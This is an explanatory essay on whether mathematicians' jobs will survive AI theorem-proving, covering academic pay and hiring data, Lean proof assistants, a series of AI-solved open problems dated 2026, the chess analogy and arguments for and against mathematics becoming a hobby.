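# Will mathematicians keep their jobs when machines prove theorems, and what does the answer imply for other knowledge work?

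## What mathematicians are paid to do, and what machines can now prove

Mathematicians study numbers, shapes and abstract structures by proving things about them. A proof that something holds for every whole number, or for every surface of a certain kind, must leave no case out, and for most of the subject's history only people could find such proofs. Computers took over arithmetic in the middle of the twentieth century but did little of the proving until the 2020s, when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind applied large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in turn) to mathematical problems. In 2026 their systems settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, among them the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. Mathematicians now argue over whether anyone will keep paying people to do mathematics. That depends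 partly on what employers pay mathematicians for today, and they pay for proofs less often than an outsider might think.

### The job and who pays for it

An academic mathematician's job combines several tasks. Mathematicians teach courses ranging from calculus for engineering students to advanced seminars, and they do research, which means finding new theorems and writing them up as papers. Senior mathematicians also supervise doctoral students, who in the United States take a median of six years to finish, according to *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles* from NCSES, the federal statistical office for science and engineering. Mathematicians referee papers for journals as well. An editor sends each submission to one or two specialists, who check the argument, which can take months if the proof is hard, and judge whether the paper deserves publication.

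An American public university pays a professor one salary for teaching and research together, without itemising how much is for each. Most of that money comes from tuition and the state's budget. Private universities also rely on tuition, and the rich ones also draw on their endowments, invested gifts whose income often pays for named chairs. Research grants, which in pure mathematics come mostly from the National Science Foundation, pay for professors' summer months, postdoctoral researchers, students' time and travel. Journals generally pay referees nothing, so the referee's university bears the cost. In much of Europe the state pays a larger share and students a smaller one, but salaries cover much the same mix of work.

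Academic mathematicians' jobs depend mostly on teaching. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) says these jobs exist partly because some students choose mathematics for enjoyment. The more substantial reason, he thinks, is the service courses that departments teach to future engineers, programmers and business graduates. Avigad is not hostile to the machines, as he directs an American institute that promotes computer-aided reasoning. Teaching also pays for the training of researchers. Of the people who took American doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2024, 63% had lived mainly on teaching assistantships.

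Yet universities hire and promote professors largely for their research. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls this arrangement a bluff. He writes that institutions fund mathematics as though its product were theorems and justify the funding by pointing to teaching. In his view, the real product is human understanding, which nobody buys directly.

A machine that proves theorems does not by itself remove the income behind most mathematicians' salaries, but it may remove the measure universities use to decide whom to pay. Machines that do calculus homework for engineering students, who have had them for some time, threaten that income more directly.

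### Posts, pay and the odds of a permanent job

The United States had about 47,670 jobs for college mathematics teachers in May 2025, according to the government estimate reproduced in Wagedex's *Mathematical Science Teachers, Postsecondary Salary*. Their median pay was $79,940 a year; a tenth earned $49,180 or less and a tenth $139,340 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 25-1022.00*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put the median at $81,020 two years earlier, so pay had stalled before any machine proved a famous theorem. More than a third of the jobs in 2023 were at junior colleges, two-year institutions whose staff mostly teach.

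Research mathematicians are a smaller group. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions* reports that 19,900 people with doctorates in mathematics or statistics worked at such institutions in 2023. Of these, 11,600 had tenure, a permanent appointment that a university can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Another 2,950 were on the tenure track, the probationary years that lead to tenure. The other roughly 5,300 were neither tenured nor on the tenure track.

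Many mathematicians work outside education. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* counts 38,500 employed people with mathematics doctorates in 2023, of whom 21,300 worked in education, 15,750 in business or industry and 1,450 in government. Many others have no doctorate. BLS's *Mathematicians and Statisticians* lists 34,600 jobs in 2024, with median pay of $104,350 and a master's degree as the usual entry requirement. Firms hire these people to analyse data, price risk, design algorithms or secure communications, and hardly any sell theorems. Industry also pays better than universities. Across all of science and engineering, the median salary for someone with a doctorate was $175,000 at a for-profit company and $105,000 at a four-year college or university, according to NCSES's *Median annual salary* table for scientists and engineers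 with doctorates.

In Britain, 3.5% of people who take a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics appear to get a permanent academic research post, according to a diagram in the Royal Society's *The Scientific Century* (2010). The diagram also shows 53% leaving academia at once and 0.45% becoming professors. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) tells Cambridge students that 30% secure a permanent academic position and 3.5% stay for a whole career. He acknowledges that the figures cover all these subjects, but he seems to have misread the diagram. The 30% appear to be people still in early-career research, and the label "Permanent Research Staff" belongs to the 3.5%. The arithmetic fits this reading, since 30% is the sum of the 26.5% who go on to careers outside science and the 3.5% who get permanent research posts. Harris (2012), in *Academics and the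 other 96%*, read the diagram the same way. The data date from the 2000s, and the diagram omits anyone who returned to academic science from another sector.

The odds look better than 3.5% in mathematics. As a rough check, Chiodo sampled postwar mathematicians in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online family tree of supervisors and students. He found that about a quarter of their doctoral graduates had gone on to produce doctoral graduates themselves, which usually takes a permanent post. American figures suggest a similar share. Tenured and tenure-track staff at four-year institutions make up 38% of all employed mathematics and statistics doctorates, but that includes people hired decades ago, and a student's chances today depend on how many posts open each year. If a career in such a post lasts about thirty years (a guess), some 485 of the 14,550 posts fall vacant each year. American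 universities awarded 2,004 doctorates in the field in 2024, so there is about one post for every four graduates, before counting candidates from abroad. Universities advertise more than 485 posts. Jahan, Barr and colleagues (2022), reporting for the American Mathematical Society, counted 794 tenure-track positions in mathematics under recruitment in 2018–19, but some of those go to people who already hold a post elsewhere.

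Few new doctors in mathematics and statistics go straight into a tenure-track job. Among those who reported their plans in NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* for 2024, 33.5% had a postdoctoral position, 38.3% had a job and 26.4% were still looking. Fewer than half of the jobs were academic, and fewer than half of those were on the tenure track, or about 7% of the whole group.

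Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences*, explain why training more people does not create more faculty vacancies. In their model, the vacancies in a year equal the number of faculty multiplied by the rate at which faculty leave, V = aF, and hires equal either V or the number of candidates, whichever is smaller. More doctorates do not raise V, so the extra candidates pile up in temporary postdoctoral posts. They chose several of the parameters for plausibility instead of fitting them to hiring records, so the model illustrates a mechanism and cannot forecast numbers. If machines lead universities to want fewer mathematicians, universities will mostly leave vacancies unfilled, because tenure protects the people who already have posts. The loss will fall on people in their twenties and thirties, many of whom are already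 rethinking their plans.

### Theorems, proofs and proof assistants

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved, and a single counterexample disproves it. A proof is a chain of steps, each following logically from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a short example. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves remainder one when divided by any prime on the list. Any prime that divides this number is therefore missing from the list.

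Journal proofs mix prose and symbols. They skip steps that a specialist can fill in, and referees sometimes miss a gap. A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if it has no gaps. In Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, a user writes the definitions, the statement and the argument in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. A shared library, Mathlib, contains many definitions and theorems that users have already formalised.

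Doing this by hand is slow. In early 2024 the student Sidharth Hariharan and the mathematician Maryna Viazovska began translating into Lean her proof that a particular arrangement of spheres is the densest possible in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined, and the project ran for almost two years before an AI company, Math Inc., finished it with a proving program called Gauss, using the volunteers' plan and groundwork. Avigad, who recounts this, considers the formal proof close to worthless on its own, because nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers had wanted to understand the argument better and to build a library that others could use.

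Automated theorem proving, the production of proofs by machine with or without human guidance, is older than language models. In 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. Language models add good guesses at the next step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. A person or a model first translates the problem into a formal statement. Lean keeps track of what remains to prove and which facts are available. The language model receives this as text and proposes a step, such as "argue by induction" or "rewrite the left side with this lemma". Lean carries out the step and returns either new, hopefully simpler, goals or an error, and the model then proposes another step. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the complete proof and accepts or rejects it. A model that is wrong nine times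 in ten can therefore still produce a reliable proof, since its mistakes only use up computing time.

Jiang and colleagues stress that the kernel establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms and the library. It does not check whether the statement means what the mathematicians intended, or whether the result is new or matters. If a translator mistakenly adds a condition that no object satisfies, the theorem becomes trivially true and the kernel will accept it. So somebody still has to read the statement, though not necessarily the proof.

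### The results of 2026

In February, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research, the sort of intermediate results that mathematicians prove on the way to something else. They had already solved each one with an unpublished proof of about five pages. The commercial systems they tried, from Google and OpenAI, did poorly, but they also invited AI developers to attempt the problems, and Google DeepMind's program Aletheia got six of the ten right. This surprised Avigad, who suspected that others were surprised too. Three months later, AI systems began to solve famous open problems.

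In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n. The question had been open for 80 years. Mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel 2026).

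On 20 July, a few days before the International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomials to send one point to another. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. Collas credits Alpöge with the result, while Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, credits Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The counterexample fits in a tweet, and checking it only requires computing one determinant and confirming that the map sends two particular points to the same place.

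On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten long-open problems, including a proof that a "non-sofic" group exists. Most experts already believed in this kind of algebraic object. People helped to prepare the manuscripts, each argument came with a Lean certificate, and the company declined to claim human authorship. It put the computing cost at roughly $2,000 per problem, little more than a week's median pay for an American college mathematics teacher. Collas objects that this figure covers only a successful attempt and leaves out the cost of the search. OpenAI did not reveal how many problems it had tried, and he estimates that each version of a leading model costs $200–500 million to develop and lasts about six months.

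The objection is fair, but outsiders lack the numbers to judge how much it matters. If OpenAI had failed on forty-nine problems for every one it solved, at the same price each, a solution would have cost $100,000, or about fifteen months of that teacher's pay. A company also spreads development costs over everything else the model does. So the true price could be fifty times the reported one and still look modest beside the years that specialists had spent on these problems. But the reported price doesn't show how much it would cost to solve a particular problem chosen in advance, which is what a person or institution that wanted an answer would need to know.

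On 8 September 2026, a Millennium Prize Problem was solved with AI for the first time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had named seven of these problems in 2000, offering a million dollars for each, and only one had been solved before. The new result showed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down into infinities. How much people contributed is disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its models had solved the problem, and that a dispute over authorship and standards broke out immediately. Howlett instead describes mathematicians using an opaque combination of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that the breakdown can happen even without an outside force acting on the fluid.

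OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated results on 6 October. Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, discusses the most important in *The Mathocalypse*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. According to Pagel, just under half of the hundreds of results OpenAI released during the year came with Lean proofs, and few people, if any, fully understand them.

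The Riemann hypothesis came next. It says where the zeta function equals zero, and those locations govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines. Going by Pagel's description of this kind of work, Alpöge framed the question and steered. The system proposed strategies, broke the problem into smaller claims and ran many attempts in parallel, with some AI agents supervising others and dropping lines that led nowhere. Almost nobody was surprised that the hypothesis was true, since computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion cases.

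Then on 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, spaces that one can match with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. Lean has checked the main result. (The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003, is a different question.)

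Pagel tried to measure the jump using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and help from Claude. She counted about three solutions to famous problems a year from 2015 to 2025, with no stated use of AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with it. The exact ratio means little, because Wikipedia's editors decide which problems are famous and the thirteen include a candidate theory in physics. Those limitations don't as easily explain why all thirteen involved AI.

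### What the machines still did badly

Four of the seven Millennium problems still had no complete solution in early December, but the list of unsolved problems shrinks every few months, so it is a poor guide to what machines cannot do. The machines' more interesting weaknesses are in the parts of research that come before and after the proof.

Before anything can be proved, someone has to decide what is worth defining and asking. Collas wrote in August that no system yet made that choice, and that machines worked within definitions and libraries that people had built. He did not know whether this was a limit of principle or of engineering, and said he would not bet against scale. Jiang and colleagues likewise list generating conjectures and concepts among the field's unfinished work. Evidence from the autumn has weakened the broader claim that machines only recombine existing ideas. Dana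 Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof introduces a completely new construction. But finding a new construction is still some way from asking a new question, and people had posed the questions behind all the dated results above, from May to December.

After a theorem is proved, someone has to explain the proof. Pagel wrote that at the end of November nobody had read the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It almost certainly contains new techniques, or new links between branches of mathematics, but no one knows where they are. Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would run past 250,000 pages. At fifty pages a day, it would take almost fourteen years to read.

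## The case that mathematics becomes a hobby

Some people expect machines to learn to choose questions and explain answers as well, and conclude that mathematics will stop being a job. Their argument has four steps:

1. Machines will do every part of a mathematician's work better than people do it, and more cheaply.
2. Society pays for mathematics because it is useful elsewhere.
3. People who use a mathematical result do not care who or what found it.
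4. So the pay will end, and people who love the subject will carry on without it, as a few people still do sums in their heads.

Arithmetic has already stopped being a profession. Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, recalls that "computer" was once a human job title and asks whether the job of "mathematician" will disappear too.

### Why chess survived

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and a national master at chess, gives the fullest version of the argument in *On chess and mathematics* (2026). He wrote it in August for readers who might find chess reassuring. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs have kept improving, and a free one on a phone now plays so well that players treat its evaluation of a position as the truth. People soon lost interest in matches between humans and machines,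 but they play and watch human chess as eagerly as ever.

Chess opponents used to analyse their games together afterwards, and many now just check the computer's analysis. Programs have also made cheating a bigger problem, though Häggström considers it fairly contained. Grandmasters prepare their openings with programs, and club players copy the grandmasters.

Correspondence chess, in which players take days or weeks over a move, fared much worse. Nobody can stop a player at home from consulting a program, so the rules allow programs, and top players almost always draw. The 2022 world championship had 17 players and 136 games. One player, Aleksander Dronov, died with ten games unfinished, and his opponents in those games received the points. The other 126 games all ended in draws, so those ten opponents tied for the title.

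Häggström argues that ordinary chess survived because its appeal depends on people. An amateur who let a machine choose the moves would have nothing left to enjoy. Fans want to see how Hikaru Nakamura reacts when Magnus Carlsen unexpectedly gives up a pawn, and to guess what he is feeling. Hardly any of them follow games between programs.

Even so, the audience for chess supports few players. Fewer than a hundred are often said to earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees, and several thousand more scrape by with the help of coaching and writing. Mathematics pays far more people, and pays them better. In the late 1990s a teammate urged Häggström to work harder at his chess. He declined because he enjoyed chess and mathematics about equally, and only mathematics had given him academic posts and a good salary.

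Taxpayers provide most of the money for those posts, and in his view they support mathematics for the sake of engineers, economists and scientists. People who cross a bridge want it to stay up and don't care whether a person or a machine did the mathematics. If machines do it better for less money, society has little reason to buy the human product. Mathematics also has no fans who would pay to watch. A reader of Häggström's blog argued more harshly that athletes and board-game players entertain others, while the work of research mathematicians interests only research mathematicians.

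Governments could fund mathematics as an art, but Häggström points out that taxpayers already ask why they should subsidise opera, whose audience is tiny next to that of pop music. The audience for a beautiful new idea in a proof is smaller still, because only specialists in that subfield can appreciate it. Talks on Pythagoras' theorem might reach more people, but he doubts that they would pay the salaries of everyone now employed as a mathematician. He is probably right that they would not support so many jobs. But many European states subsidise opera despite the objection, so a state that treated mathematics as an art might still employ a few mathematicians.

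### Forecasts, old and new

The idea that computers would replace mathematicians is decades old. Paul Cohen, who showed in 1963 that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, believed it, according to Math Scholar's *Computer theorem prover verifies sophisticated new result* (2021). The article describes its writer's 1983 conversation with Cohen, who was convinced that the future of mathematics lay in artificial intelligence.

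In 2000 the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers published "Rough Structure and Classification", an essay with a section headed "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?" *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) describes a dialogue he imagined there, set two or three decades in the future, between a mathematician and a computer that is very helpful but does nothing particularly clever. Chatbots had reached that stage by the time Kontorovich wrote, and they passed it within months. A hostile blog post, *The Politics of Timothy Gowers. 2* (2012), accused Gowers of advocating "the elimination of mathematics as a significant human activity". Gowers now expects the models to keep improving quickly and concedes that he may be clinging to the hope that people will go on contributing for a while, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

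Opinion changed quickly in 2026. In April, the reporter for Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had spoken to nobody who thought AI would replace mathematicians. By July, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was predicting that AI would be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said it would very shortly become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he had stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for a career that might not exist. He was also leaving to join OpenAI's safety team.

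Scott Aaronson was less sure at first. In May, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, he wondered whether people would be left with choosing the questions and understanding the answers, but acknowledged that the machines might soon stop improving. By September, after the Navier–Stokes result, he had largely made up his mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. If he proved another, it would be "for my or others' enjoyment or edification". He also wrote that he had no idea what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

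These are forecasts of what machines will be able to do, and cautious forecasters have lately done badly at predicting this. The hobby argument also requires a forecast of what governments and universities will choose to pay for, and Tsimerman and Aaronson have no special knowledge of that.

### Every part of the work, at a lower price

The claim that machines will do *every* part of the work is much stronger than the claim that they will prove theorems. Fernando Borretti, a programmer, defends the stronger claim in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), published the day after OpenAI announced its ten solutions in August. He goes through the roles that mathematicians propose to keep and rejects each one. Häggström thinks Borretti is more likely right than wrong.

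Borretti argues that machines will have better taste in problems than people, so a person who picks the problems will eventually get worse results than one who hands over a proof checker and pays the bill. So far, people have still posed the questions. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) urges mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to mathematics and start asking what they want to happen. If choosing questions is an act of will, a machine with better taste does not make the choice pointless. That may be a reason to keep doing mathematics, but it doesn't explain why anyone else should pay for it.

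Borretti doesn't think people will be needed to teach what the machines discover either. He says machines will be better teachers, and nobody will want explanations of the newest mathematics anyway. The Unique Games proof gives him some support, because a model could already explain part of it on request. Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, found OpenAI's machine-written paper too poorly presented to read without AI help. But when she asked one of OpenAI's models for the claims she needed about one component of the proof, it assembled them from all over the paper.

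Or people could decide which results belong in the shared body of mathematics, and make them clear and simple. Borretti expects machines to do this better than people too. For now, people still do some of it. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, an open problem for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention", as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

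Borretti thinks mathematicians could be the machines' students only for a time, because the newest results will eventually lie so far from elementary mathematics that even a specialist could not reach them in a lifetime of study. The Riemann proof already looks that remote, although mathematicians often find much shorter routes to a theorem once they know it is true. Aaronson expects that explaining and rebuilding this proof will take years (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

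Finally, Borretti argues that no human has to understand the results. He imagines machines doing the mathematics, other machines turning it into science, and others turning the science into engineering. Firms that insist on human understanding would lose to firms that don't.

Borretti acknowledges that all of this is prediction and gives what he considers the best argument against it. Developers improve these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds and works best where a program can check success. Lean can check a proof, but no program can check whether a definition is worth having or a question worth asking, so progress on those judgments may be slower. Borretti replies that billions of dollars and thousands of clever people are devoted to the problem. That is a reason to expect progress, but not by any particular date.

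Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes a related objection more forcefully. He argues that present systems improve against goals that people supply, and that nobody can say what goal would have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He also calls Tsimerman's forecast irresponsible, partly because it demoralises the young, but a demoralising forecast can still be correct. Tsimerman has heard similar objections before. He told Understanding AI that sceptics said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that one that could win contests would never do research.

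OpenAI said its August results each took about $2,000 of computing, but Aaronson reports that the Navier–Stokes solution cost at least $15 million, enough to pay an American college mathematics teacher the median salary for about 190 years. Mathematicians have probably spent more than 190 years of combined work on the problem, so the machine may still have been cheaper. For less famous questions, the costs of using machines and mathematicians are closer than they look, because mathematicians are cheap to employ, as the economist Noah Smith has argued.

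### Why anyone pays for pure mathematics

This case depends mostly on the premise that society pays for mathematics because of its uses. But governments have long paid for mathematics with no use in mind. Aaronson knows of no direct practical application for any of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, though he expects people to find applications for some of the ideas once they understand them. Yet universities employed people to work on these problems for decades.

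Häggström grants in a footnote that pure mathematics gets funded despite its unclear relevance, but he believes the funding would shrink to almost nothing if mathematics as a whole were not so useful in applications. On this account, a government funds the whole subject because it cannot tell in advance which parts will be useful.

Nobody can run that experiment, but the way mathematicians defend their budgets is a clue. In 2021 the London Mathematical Society helped to launch a campaign called Protect Pure Maths. Gowers, one of its champions, told the New Statesman (2021) that pure mathematicians had worked out the theory of how diseases spread through networks before covid arrived. The article also mentioned Alan Turing's codebreaking and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, which is one of the largest employers of pure mathematicians. So even a campaign for pure mathematics appealed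 to usefulness, presumably because its organisers thought ministers would listen to nothing else. *Mathematical folklore* (2026) contains the same admission, that mathematicians define themselves by their creativity while others have defined their discipline by its utility.

Some officials may already be drawing Häggström's conclusion. Two people interviewed by Understanding AI mentioned a recent White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

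Still, "almost nothing" seems too strong. Universities also employ philosophers, historians and classicists, whose research has little practical use. If mathematics lost its practical justification, it might shrink to the size of those subjects, which would be a disaster for today's doctoral students, but the profession would survive.

Teaching is a bigger gap in the argument. Mathematicians' jobs depend mostly on service courses, but Häggström's August argument is about results. In his earlier post, *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, he noted that he had not discussed undergraduate education. Teaching engineers is useful in his sense, so his second premise covers it. His third premise doesn't obviously cover it, because students may care a lot whether a person teaches the class. The conclusion that pay ends also requires that either students accept machines as teachers or engineers stop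 learning calculus because machines do it for them. Both are possible, but neither follows from a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the users of a result care about

The claim that users do not care who found a result seems right for engineers, and proof assistants strengthen it. Readers used to rely partly on the reputation of a proof's author, but Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. Aaronson notes that none of the AI results with a Lean certificate had needed retracting by 20 November, while several without one had. He also warns that Lean has had bugs that allowed false proofs, and wants them fixed urgently.

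Mathematicians are the main users of pure mathematics, and Aaronson writes that they will not be satisfied until they can explain the ideas themselves. But this does not oblige anyone else to pay for them to reach that understanding. Aaronson similarly argues that colleagues who want companies to leave open problems alone offer no reason why this would serve the public as well as their own careers.

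Loh (2026) argues in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* that people must stay in control of AI in every field, which will require more skilled people than the world has. If he is right, users have a reason to care about human understanding, because the firms Borretti describes that do without it would be dangerous, and governments might forbid them. But the jobs Loh has in mind involve steering and controlling AI, and someone could hold one without ever being paid to prove a theorem.

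### Mathematics without pay

Many mathematicians accept much of the argument but reject its conclusion that mathematics will become a hobby. In Koberda and Kontorovich's *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), Kontorovich says that people will still do mathematics for money. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch expect the profession to shift its focus from priority and publication to understanding and judgement. Even if they are wrong, tenure would probably keep mathematicians' pay from stopping all at once.

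The unpaid future may be less cheerful than the word "hobby" suggests. Rivera (2026), in *On the impact of AI on the mathematical practice*, separates mathematics as a vocation, which people can follow alone or together, from mathematics as a profession, with its universities, journals and competition. If the two are separate, the vocation could continue without the salaries. Borretti doubts it. He still writes code for pleasure but finds the community worse, because people who used to discuss programming languages now discuss how to manage AI agents, and a project made by hand attracts careless machine-written contributions. He thinks very few people keep up any activity for long on private enjoyment alone, since they also want to be useful and to have others notice.

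Tsimerman questions whether mathematicians would still enjoy the work. Many mainly like solving problems, he wrote in May, and if that disappears they "might not want to do it anymore". He was describing people like himself, who want to be first to the answer.

Judging by chess, mathematics contests would hold up better than research. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, as at a chess tournament held in a hall, the organisers can keep machines out and the contestants can see one another struggle. Research is more like correspondence chess. It takes months, it happens out of sight, and nobody can tell how much of a proof came from a program. People still enter correspondence tournaments, but the only games won in the 2022 championship were against a player who had died.

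## The case that mathematicians will move on to harder work

Mathematical research involves several tasks, so mathematicians who lose one to a program may still have others to do, unlike chess players, whose only task in the game is choosing the next move. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), Shurui Liu of Stanford University, who helps build programs that solve problems and check proofs, lists six stages of research: noticing a pattern and conjecturing an explanation, solving the problem, checking the solution, working out why it is true, communicating it and applying it elsewhere. Many mathematicians expect machines to take over the solving and checking and leave them more time for the rest, much as some of NASA's human computers became programmers when electronic machines took over their calculations.

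In his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, quoted by Understanding AI, the University of Wisconsin–Madison mathematician Jordan Ellenberg wrote that computers had already turned many calculations that once counted as research into chores. Mathematicians, he wrote, had stayed ahead and remained employed. If machines went on to do much of what mathematicians now call research, he expected mathematicians to reclassify it as "computation" and do something else. He made an exception for machines that surpass human mental powers completely.

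Yu Deng of the University of Chicago gave much the same answer in July 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal. He expects mathematicians to come up with theories, ideas and frameworks while AI fills in some of the technical details. When AI gets stronger, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Some researchers already work like this. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex and asks it to prove things, but he first decides what the project is about and which methods to use.

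Ellenberg and Deng are partly describing a change of labels. Mathematicians can call any task a technical detail once a machine does it, but that doesn't guarantee that they will have other work to do.

In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi sorted the summer's AI results into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, like the one to the Jacobian conjecture. The others applied known techniques where no expert had thought to use them. For example, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture with ideas from algebraic number theory. Schneier and Rafi think a specialist in that field would probably have found a counterexample by looking for one, but no such specialist had a reason to look.

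Schneier and Rafi had not yet seen a machine develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Much of mathematics proceeds this way, with someone identifying the objects that matter and building a theory about them. Both are confident that machines will do this someday, and guess that it will be "sooner rather than later", so they expect mathematicians to keep their lead only in the short term.

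### Cheap proofs and an endless supply of questions

When one step of a job becomes cheap, the other steps become the bottleneck, and people will pay more for them. Moradifam (2026) applies this to research in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that conceptual insight, framing problems and creative judgement become more valuable as machines take over routine work.

Suppose a mathematician spends two weeks finding a question, six proving the theorem and two writing it up. If a machine does the proving at almost no cost, a paper takes four weeks instead of ten, and each week of the mathematician's time produces a quarter of a paper instead of a tenth. If the machine also does the writing, each week produces half a paper. As long as somebody wants the extra papers, the mathematician's time becomes more valuable with each task the machine takes over, until the machine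 can find the questions too. It can then produce papers on its own, and the mathematician's time adds very little.

The argument also needs a supply of new questions. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, says in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) that the supply is infinite and that the questions can get harder without limit. He adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computing. OpenAI's October release supports this last point. According to Liu, the company's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company released 722 manuscripts. Even if each manuscript solved a different problem, more than four-fifths of the attempts led to nothing that OpenAI published.

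But an infinite supply of questions helps mathematicians only if they can answer some that machines cannot. In Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (February 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI might become so good at proving theorems that if it fails on a conjecture "you might as well not try". The problems left over from October are presumably the harder ones, at least for machines, so they give people work only if people and machines find different things hard. Tao thinks they do, and calls AI's performance "extremely jagged", meaning astounding at some tasks and inadequate at others.

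### Predictions about what machines would not do

People who named AI's shortcomings in mathematics have often had to change their minds quickly. In February, Martin Hairer, another Fields medalist, said in the New York Times that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. Fortnow, who quotes the remark, did not disagree but noted that a few months earlier he would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem. He still expected change to come "slower rather than faster". OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture three months later.

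In March 2025, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers on its own as good as the best published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, which made sense only if he put his chance of losing below a quarter. That July, after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025), but the proof came sixteen months later.

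Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet. He conceded in August. No AI paper had yet appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the journal he had taken as his standard, but he thought one soon would. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said he had expected the models to work in a more human way, so that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. That expectation was wrong, because the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". But he had also overestimated how many human skills a machine would need, because the models' superhuman knowledge made up for skills they lacked.

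Even after losing, he sees a plausible case that mathematics is entering a period of extraordinary growth, if universities and funders adapt. Earlier in the year, he told Scientific American that he expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

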